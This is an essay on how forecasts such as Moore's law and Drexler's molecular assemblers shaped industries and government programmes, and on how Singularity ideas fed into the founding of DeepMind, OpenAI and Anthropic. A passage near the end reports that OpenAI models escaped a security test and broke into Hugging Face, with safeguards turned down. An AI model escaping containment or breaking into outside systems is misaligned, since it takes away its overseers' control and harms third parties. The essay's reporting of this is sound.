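People spending money on advanced AI today can't yet know whether their expectations are right, but older technological forecasts can be compared with what happened. The chip industry planned for decades around Moore's law, a forecast of its own progress that roughly held for most of that time. The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative using a term that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised with his vision of self-copying molecular machines, and the programme continued after interest in those machines faded.

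### Moore's forecast and its revisions

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip is so complex that defects ruin too many copies. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Mollick (2006) notes in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's graph had only five points, and that the last came from a product Fairchild had not yet released.

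The annual doubling held for the ten years. In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, predicted that it would slow. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) attributes the 65,000-fold increase in components since 1959 to three causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design that wasted less of the surface, and Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four that way. Without the cleverer design, the 16 doublings since 1959 would have been only about nine, or one every 1.7 years. Moore estimated that components would double roughly every two years by the end of the decade.

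Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years. He had counted on a new kind of memory chip that left designers almost no space to save. Mollick recounts that the chip proved too sensitive to natural background radiation.

People have since used "Moore's law" for several different trends.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
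| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months, from about 1980 |
| Mollick's measurement, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | about 26 months |
| US industry roadmap, 1994 | Complexity of a chip (fourfold every three years) | 18 months |

The 18-month and 26-month figures are more consistent than they seem. Planners in 1992 expected a memory chip's capacity to grow about 1,000-fold by 2007, which means doubling every 18 months. They also expected the chip to be 7.6 times larger, so its density would double only every 25 months.

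Moore's law looks more accurate than it was because people redefined it as the trend changed. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, contributed to this in 1977 by reusing Moore's graph in two popular articles. Moore had plotted only chips near the limit of what was possible and left out 1965 to 1968, when he could find hardly any. Noyce labelled the same curve as the complexity of circuits in general, and readers saw nearly 20 years of unbroken growth.

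### How the forecast became a deadline

MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied option prices, similarly argues that technological trends last partly because people believe they will. His example in *Knowing Machines* is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the business roughly agreed on how quickly the machines would improve, for instance tenfold every five years, and designers used this estimate to decide how fast the next one had to be. One designer told MacKenzie that he had aimed for ten times the speed of the previous model. An expert expected the chips to become four times faster, so the designer used parallel processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The estimate also restrained designers, because aiming far beyond it would raise the risk of failure and produce a machine few customers could afford.

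As with option prices, MacKenzie does not claim that belief alone is enough, since the material world limits which trends can last. He also complained that hardly anyone had studied what caused Moore's law, and Mollick's article was partly a response to this.

Chip makers particularly need a shared forecast. A new generation of chips requires new machines for printing circuit patterns, new materials and new test equipment, all ready at about the same time. Suppliers must start work years ahead, and one that finishes alone can't sell its product. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody writes that even chip executives are largely locked into the law because they believe their collaborators and competitors are.

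The industry wrote the forecast down in the 1990s, after a more ambitious plan failed to win its support. In April 1991 nearly 100 people from companies, universities and the US government met to plan MicroTech 2000, which would have brought chip-making forward by about a generation, to features 0.12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide by 2000. Spencer and Seidel (2004) recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* that people in the industry generally thought this possible but questioned whether it would be profitable. In November 1992 Moore chaired a meeting of about 200 people in Texas, who drew up a 15-year roadmap that put 0.12 microns in 2004. Government backing had not been enough to commit companies that doubted the economics to the earlier date.

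The roadmap also had a political purpose. One organiser told Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap* that three people had been asking the government to fund three different programmes to save the industry, which needed to "speak with one voice".

The 1992 planners divided the work among 11 technical groups and allocated the cost of processing a silicon wafer, with 35% for printing the patterns. Nearly 300 people took part in the 1994 update, which planned 15 years ahead and assumed that complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted that this was achievable, but according to Spencer and Seidel, the committee kept the old rate because nobody could agree on how progress would slow. SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers and the US government, made the roadmap its strategic plan, and government agencies used it to help set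 research priorities. In 1997 organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* dates the first international roadmap to 1998.

Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed Moore's law as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep to its schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law heavily and set up the roadmaps. Moore remembered the early years differently and told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. If he was right, belief in the forecast contributed little to the first decade of doubling, because firms were not yet using it as a target.

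### How much of the trend belief explains

Competition explains part of what looks like self-fulfilment in Moore's law. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40% of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. When the next generation of memory chips came due, American firms tried to include technology meant for the generation after it and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory. Mollick argues that before foreign competition, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation and slowed the trend. The Japanese firms may have aimed for the expected date, so belief could still have mattered, but delay was expensive because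 a late firm could lose the market to its competitors.

We can roughly test the roadmaps by comparing their dates with what happened. The 1994 roadmap scheduled 0.13-micron features for 2004, but Intel began producing them in 2001. The forecast was slightly self-defeating because every firm knew the date it had to beat. Other targets were too ambitious. The 1992 roadmap projected 16-gigabit memory chips for 2007, but the largest in ordinary production that year held 1 or 2 gigabits, partly because makers found it cheaper to keep the chips small. The roadmaps seem to have coordinated suppliers well, while competition and cost determined how fast the industry moved.

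Belief in Moore's law did little to prevent its slowdown. Early in 2016 Intel postponed its 10-nanometre chips from that year to 2017, as MIT Technology Review reported, and volume production did not begin until 2019. The last international semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) summarises its forecast that by 2021 making transistors smaller would no longer be economical, though makers could still stack them in layers. According to HPCwire, the roadmap's experts insisted that Moore's law would continue and blamed the press for decades of declaring it dead too early. Whether it has continued depends on the definition, since density can rise without smaller transistors. Chip makers have kept raising density since 2021, at longer intervals and greater cost.

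The shared roadmap ended because fewer companies needed it. HEXUS reports that 19 companies made leading-edge transistors in 2001 and only four in 2016, each with its own roadmap. As costs rose, the remaining companies had less to gain from a common plan and more to lose from sharing their own. Intel had promoted the law more than any other company, but this did not make the next step in miniaturisation easier, and Intel was among the companies that fell behind.

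### Drexler's assemblers

Unlike Moore, who started from a measured trend, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler started from a machine that nobody had built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, molecular devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. He calculated that an assembler able to copy itself in 1,000 seconds would have 68 billion descendants after ten hours, or 36 doublings. If the copying ran out of control, the machines could consume the living world, a scenario he called "gray goo". The doubling time in this example stays fixed, so the growth is ordinary exponential growth rather than an intelligence explosion, though both scenarios depend on a first machine that can build the next one.

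Drexler also co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology. In 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee and published a technical treatment, *Nanosystems*. The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2012), coined the title word for people like Drexler, who energetically promote a sweeping picture of the future. McCray considers them more than popularisers because they also do detailed engineering design studies and recruit supporters.

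The most famous warning about assemblers came from Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which only large states could build. Small groups could eventually use the new technologies, and some of the products could copy themselves. Joy dated his alarm to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil. He had also come to think that molecular electronics would keep Moore's law going until 2030 and make computers a million times more powerful, which implies a doubling every 18 months. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Critics replied that a ban would be unenforceable and would block medical treatments, and that Joy had ignored the social institutions that shape how people use technology.

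### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Clinton had already announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a sugar-cube-sized device holding the contents of the Library of Congress, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. Federal spending on nanoscale research rose from about $270 million in fiscal 2000 to $464 million in 2001. Much of the programme was therefore existing research with a new name and a larger budget. McCray's earlier study, *Will Small Be Beautiful?* (2005), also places the initiative in the politics that followed the Cold War, when officials and scientists justified research by its value for economic competition.

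Joy's article made the initiative's supporters more eager to distance themselves from Drexler. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, had told Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology would produce precisely targeted cancer drugs. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. He wrote that a chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms, and that a machine would need a separate manipulator for each one. Because the manipulators are also made of atoms, they would not all fit ("fat fingers"). Atoms would also stick to the manipulators instead of coming off in the right place ("sticky fingers").

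*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler denied that his design needed a finger for every atom, noting that enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already guide reactions by holding molecules in the right place. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and so could not make most of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler said his machines would position molecules mechanically, without water or enzymes. They disagreed over whether mechanical positioning could control a wide enough range of reactions outside a living cell, and no experiment had settled the question. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children. Drexler later played down the danger of self-replicating machines, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require free-roaming machines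 that copy themselves.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier House version had included a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, but Congress replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves through ordinary chemistry. In the resulting report, published in 2006, the National Research Council wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict how well Drexler's kind of manufacturing would perform. It called for experiments, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

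The social scientist Cynthia Selin explains in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) how the programme could keep the word "nanotechnology" without the molecular machines. The official definition, roughly the study and control of matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, generated little excitement by itself; that came from the futuristic visions. Scientists and officials then shifted the term from the distant future towards work they could already do. Decisions about what counted as nanotechnology also determined whose research was legitimate. Once transistor features fell below 100 nanometres, in the early 2000s, ordinary chip-making fit the definition. A widely quoted National Science Foundation forecast of a trillion-dollar market by 2015 could be right or wrong depending on whether one counted the full price of any product with a nanoscale part. The US executive branch's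 decision in September 2026 to call all AI "Super Intelligence" similarly applies a futuristic term to present technology.

Federal spending under the initiative has since passed $40 billion and has supported useful work in materials, electronics and medicine. Belief in assemblers is unlikely to explain this spending, since the programme's leaders rejected them. New microscopes that could image and move single atoms, together with discoveries like Smalley's, gave governments enough reason to fund nanoscale research. Drexler's vision probably did more to publicise the field than to win it funding, and its frightening side gave the scientists who benefited a reason to exclude him.

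### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

A promise can also mobilise people who hope it will fail. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry, after its success with memory chips, began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason with logic and understand ordinary language. In 1983 *The Fifth Generation*, by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. That year Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and the US Defense Department began Strategic Computing, spending about $1 billion on it over the following decade. The European Community followed with its ESPRIT programme in 1984. American companies formed a joint research venture in Texas, and in 1984 Congress eased antitrust law for such ventures. The Japanese project spent over 50 billion yen and built working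 parallel machines, but cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them and few customers wanted the software. Japan's rivals could act on the promise without believing all of it. But Japanese firms had just taken the memory market, so ordinary fear of Japanese industry explains much of the response, and the forecast of thinking machines may have mainly given that fear a target.

### The promises nobody remembers

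These cases show that an industry can plan for 15 years on a rate that many of its experts doubt, and that a government programme can drop the vision that made its name famous and keep growing. In both nanotechnology and the Fifth Generation project, a promoter described a machine that was still far off, officials turned the idea into a programme, and the work drifted towards what engineers could deliver. Moore's law instead began as a modest measurement and became a public deadline, and its promoters grew bolder as the trend continued.

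We can't learn from case studies how often promises of this kind succeed, because forgotten promises leave few records. Suppose that 100 promises attract serious money and 20 come true. If historians write about 16 of the successes and only 16 of the 80 failures, a reader will conclude that half of such promises come true, when the real figure is one in five. The bias could also run the other way, since a spectacular failure makes a better story than a modest success. All three cases here are famous because governments or companies acted on them, so they don't show how many visions institutions ignored.

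Chip makers could check their forecast against new products every few years, and they ended their roadmap when the two stopped matching. Believers in molecular assemblers had no such results to check, so the argument over feasibility continued while funding went to other work. Companies can test AI progress on tasks and sell the results, as chip makers did, but an intelligence explosion, like an assembler, has no partial version to sell. Investors could therefore predict next year's models correctly and still learn very little about the Singularity.

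## Documentary history: how the idea moved from essays into organisations

People close to the Singularity movement helped to found and fund companies that now lead AI research, whereas Drexler never controlled the programme that made nanotechnology famous. Emails, conference programmes and company filings from the time can establish who said what to whom, and when, but even a private email can't prove that people acted for the reasons they gave. Interviews given years later fill some of the gaps, but by then the speakers knew how events had turned out, and several had a reputation or a legal position to protect.

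### Extropians, an institute and a conference

The first people to organise around the Singularity were the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle of futurists who hoped technology would extend human life and intelligence without limit. In 1991 one of them, writing as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about, which requires money and staff.

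Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated these ideas on the Extropians' email list, wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000. He described the Singularity as a secular, beneficial event that its supporters should work towards. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to bring the Singularity about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to make one that was. The institute began to warn about the dangers of such a machine, though it still assumed that one would be built.

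The idea reached a larger public through the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the event in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It regularly drew more than 800 people. *The Singularity Summit 2007*, an announcement on Yudkowsky's email list SL4, offered tickets at $50 and a talk by Thiel on financial markets and the Singularity. In the announcement Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, admitted that AI had brought "many disappointments", but said that people who saw nothing important going on were "living in a fantasy". The speakers included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. The announcement is good evidence that the movement could attract leading engineers as speakers, but they did not necessarily agree with the organisers.

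Much of the audience came from the internet. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where AI risk was a constant subject. According to *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), a post on the forum, dozens of readers had met at the previous year's Summit. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has said that reading Yudkowsky online brought him to the subject, and he became one of its main donors. In *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010), the Foresight Institute, an old ally of the Extropians, urged Drexler's followers to attend and said it expected up to 1,100 people.

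In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at a NASA site in Silicon Valley. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies in general and had little to do with Good's intelligence explosion. At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute, which had done more than any other organisation to make the Singularity a cause, sold its name and the Singularity Summit to the university. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

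### DeepMind's first investors

DeepMind best supports the claim that this movement changed what happened. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded it in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build a machine as general as the human mind. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, their first major investor. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) also name Yudkowsky as the go-between in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, and report that Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, they report.

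Records from the time support the outline. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a talk by Hassabis on "a new approach to AGI" and one by Legg on measuring intelligence. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) cover a period starting on 23 September 2010, 39 days after the Summit ended, when the company was called Friars 2022 Limited. In the UK company register, Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that Hassabis became a director on 7 December 2010 and Luke Nosek joined the board on 23 February 2011. Nosek represented Founders Fund, Thiel's firm. The register's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* includes an issue of new shares two days after his appointment.

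Documents show that the people involved were at the same event and that the money came afterwards, but only later recollections describe the introduction. One of these also suggests that the Summit mattered less. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and had planned to win him over by talking about chess. If so, he was already looking for a way to reach Thiel before August 2010, and the Summit was a convenient one.

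Thiel's reasons for investing are harder to establish. He had co-founded the Summit and said publicly that something important was happening. But *Book review*, a LessWrong account of Mallaby's book, says he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who likes unpopular ideas could back the company because he thought other investors undervalued it, without believing the Singularity was near.

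Early investment gave Peter Thiel's Founders Fund a larger stake in DeepMind than any one founder had. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, the fund held 27% of the shares when Google bought the company in January 2014, while the three founders together held 31% and Elon Musk held 3%. Jaan Tallinn's part was smaller than people often assume. He replied to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1%. The register is consistent with this, since he became a director only in December 2011.

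Without the movement, DeepMind would probably have struggled to raise money in 2010, when few investors cared about AI. Raising it would have been much easier two years later. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, who had just shown how well neural networks could recognise images, auctioned themselves to technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The movement's contacts seem to have let DeepMind start a couple of years before ordinary commercial investors would have funded it.

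DeepMind's sale to Google is better evidence of what the founders believed, because they reportedly turned down more money to make it. According to people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more personally, but would not accept their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Google accepted the conditions and paid $650 million. The board did not last, and Google now sells military technology.

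### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI is much better documented, because Musk sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 and the court made many of their emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the first of them. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit, whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation.

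A month later Altman proposed a mission, which the LessWrong compilation *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces in full. The group would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The group would use the technology for the good of the world, and when it was not obvious how to do that, a board of five, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide. Altman had already written on his blog, in February 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

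Altman's May email repeats the argument from competition that Vinge made in 1993, but Altman was able to act on it. He treated it as nearly certain that Google would race, and on that assumption joining looks better than staying out. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being near, only on somebody continuing to try to build it. Acting on the argument can also help cause the race it assumes, because OpenAI's existence gave Google and DeepMind a rival to worry about.

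Musk has given a different account of OpenAI's origin, often saying that it exists because Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, did not take AI safety seriously. Metz and colleagues describe the two men arguing at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. If that date is right, the quarrel can't have started the project, because Altman had proposed it in May, though it may have strengthened Musk's commitment. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013. The two accounts differ by two years even though guests gathered to listen, which shows that recollections can be unreliable.

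Emails written at the time confirm the fear of DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk warning that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits.

Musk also understood that expectations attract support. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In emails that OpenAI released in March 2024, Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and they announced a commitment of $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from others. The $1 billion figure was partly meant to persuade recruits, who would join only if they thought the project could compete with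 Google.

The founders' motives show most clearly in an email from September 2017, when they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator instead. He also admitted that he and Brockman had not pushed harder on control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. The admission embarrassed them, which makes it more credible than a mission statement. Earlier in the email, after two years as Altman's closest colleagues, they still had to ask him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

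Historians are unlikely to settle the motives of OpenAI's founders from these emails. One reader of the LessWrong compilation argues that Musk would have worried about anyone in Page's position, because ambitious people who are convinced that they should do the most important thing will find fault with whoever is already doing it. Another thinks the founders were sincere and confused. Both readings fit the emails. The selection is also partial, because each side in the lawsuit had reasons to publicise the emails that helped it. For instance, OpenAI published a message from November 2015 in which Musk said an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

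The emails show that the founders talked about superhuman AI in private before they had an audience or investors to impress, so the fear was probably not only a marketing device. They don't show that the fear was necessary, because Altman might have started an AI laboratory anyway in 2015, when the field was already booming. In April 2026 Altman blamed the idea of AGI for some of the behaviour around it, writing that it has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things".

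In 2021, Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI, which they thought had become too commercial after its 2019 deal with Microsoft, and founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. Metz and colleagues base this account on interviews. The founders of DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic each thought they were the right people to build AGI because they understood its risks.

### The Charter and its definition of AGI

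OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is still the clearest case of the expectation becoming a formal commitment. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, either by building it or by helping others do so.

Good's machine had to outdo people at everything, but a system can meet the Charter's definition by outdoing them at "most" work with economic value. The Charter doesn't mention self-improvement, superintelligence or the Singularity, and a system could meet its definition without ever designing a better system. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how work is measured. Suppose office jobs account for 60% of wages but only 45% of working hours. A machine that beats people at every office task and no physical ones is AGI if we count wages but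 not if we count hours. The work that counts can also change over time, because the price of a task tends to fall once machines do it, and the task may then no longer count for much as "economically valuable" work.

The Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause is meant to make a forecast change what the company does, as forecasts do in the theory of self-defeating predictions. But OpenAI judges both the probability and whether the rival is safety-conscious, so it could decline to act without breaking its promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

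The promise to step aside is missing from the principles that Altman published in April 2026. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) interprets the new text as less concerned with AGI and more with distributing AI widely. The reduced concern with AGI is debatable, since the mission sentence still names it. The missing promise is more telling. Altman now expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't specify what would trigger this or offer to step aside. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also altered the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine filings, and dropped the last reference to safety in the 2025 form.

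The 2026 principles also link belief to spending more directly than anything in the Charter. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small looks weird, and that a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity" drives it. He thus attributes his company's investment to an expectation about the future, though a chief executive would also write this if the real reason were to keep rivals from getting the chips.

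### From "Singularity" to "AGI" to "superintelligence"

The organisations changed their vocabulary as they grew. "Artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology for a Foresight Institute conference. It caught on in the following decade after Legg suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book. Goertzel organised the annual AGI conference and had been director of research at the institute that became MIRI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). The term therefore came from the same circle as "Singularity", though nothing in its wording shows the connection.

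The term AGI was easier to use in business than the Singularity. The Singularity is an event after which nobody can predict anything, which makes it difficult to ask a board to fund, and by 2010 it was associated with Kurzweil's hopes of immortality and with jokes about religion. AGI is something that engineers can build and a company can own. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, in a partnership whose terms came to depend on when AGI arrived.

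"Superintelligence" became a respectable term after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book of that name in 2014, which both Altman and Musk read. The word let executives and officials discuss a machine that might escape human control without discussing the end of history. By 2023 OpenAI was proposing ways to govern superintelligence, and companies soon put the word in names such as Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025). In his 2026 principles, Altman uses it to warn of a few companies "controlling superintelligence", but uses the milder "truly general AI" for what OpenAI wants to give everyone.

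Dated texts establish the order in which the words became common, but the reasons for that order are inferred. Each word may also have lost its appeal as products came closer to what it described. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had effectively arrived, and a company can't easily raise money to build something that its main supplier says already exists.

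### The Singularity returns

Altman revived the word "singularity" in June 2025 with his essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff had started and described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI tools help people do AI research faster. He said this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. On 20 May 2026 Hassabis said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to the dates in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Altman went further on 25 July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk had posted the same claim on 22 July. Musk had been making it since January. Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

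The statements differ a good deal when set against Good's intelligence explosion and the greater-than-human minds that Vinge thought would make the future unforeseeable.

| Statement | Good's meaning (1965) | Vinge's meaning (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | No. Tools speed up human researchers | No. The essay forecasts the next few years in some detail |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Not yet, and he did not claim it | Not yet, and he did not claim it |
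| Altman, July 2026 | No. He expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028 | Unclear, because he gave no definition |
| Musk, July 2026 | No. He said AI was superhuman at "many things", and Good required all | Arguable, if "many things" is enough |

The source for Altman's 2028 estimate is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Russell used the estimate to argue that Altman did not believe his own claim. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. That objection applies less to Good's meaning, since a machine could design better machines on somebody's instructions.

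Only James Barrat, who has written books warning about AI, agreed with Altman in Shivam's survey of replies. Barrat said AI had "slipped from our control", citing as proof an incident that month in which OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus disagreed, pointing out that people at OpenAI started the test with the usual safeguards turned down. He also judged that current systems could manage at most two of ten tasks from a bet about what AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

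Bostrom took a middle position. He compared the moment to falling into a black hole, whose boundary a person might cross without noticing, and said that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement because they can't keep learning after training. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast with people still in charge, which fits that description well. But if nobody can tell from inside whether the crossing has happened, the claim "we are in the Singularity" cannot be proved wrong, so it is not a forecast.

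In the summer of 2026, investors again funded ventures that used the language of self-improving AI, though the researchers involved had also seen the systems improve. Axios reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, with computing power from Google and funding led by two venture capital firms. Discovery Loop plans to build an automated research system and use it first to improve its own AI. Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000 to build something similar, with a few donors and an email list.

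## Textual studies: the case for reading the Singularity as a narrative

Emails and company registers show how the Singularity reached founders and investors, but they explain less well why the idea persuaded anyone in 2000 or 2010, when AI systems could do very little. Several groups of critics have looked for the answer in the writing itself. They read the Singularity as a narrative and compare it with religious accounts of the end of the world, political doctrines, or the promises companies make to attract money. Some also conclude that the Singularity isn't coming, but the form of a narrative can't establish that.

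### The religious reading

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers inherited from medieval monks the belief that practical arts could restore the perfection humanity lost in the Fall. He traced this belief through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI, where he saw the hope of freeing the mind from the body as a late version of the hope for salvation.

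Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the parallel more precise in "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), which compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and early Christian apocalyptic texts. In both he found people who feel alienated from the present world, expect a new one soon, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. Drawing on Geraci, the Social Science Research Council adds that in both cases a period of upheaval must precede paradise. Geraci thought the promises also raised the prestige of robotics and helped it win public support.

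| Feature | Apocalyptic texts | Singularity writing | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent end | God will soon end the present age | Kurzweil's merger of human and machine in 2045 | Kurzweil gets his date from a curve that others can check |
| An elect | The faithful, who can read the signs | Singularitarians, and founders who think they are the right people to build AGI | Kurzweil expects nearly everyone to benefit |
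| Transcendence of the body | Resurrection in bodies that don't decay | Minds copied into computers | Good's intelligence explosion needs no copying of minds |
| Upheaval before paradise | War and plague, then a new Jerusalem | Lost jobs or lost control, then abundance | Yudkowsky expects extinction unless people stop building |

Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his father, who died at 57, is the best example of the Singularity as a narrative. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he describes a person as a "mind file", a profound piece of software that nobody has backed up, and traces his interest in future technology to his father's death. He is certain that his father will return. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky similarly looking forward to perfect health and immortality.

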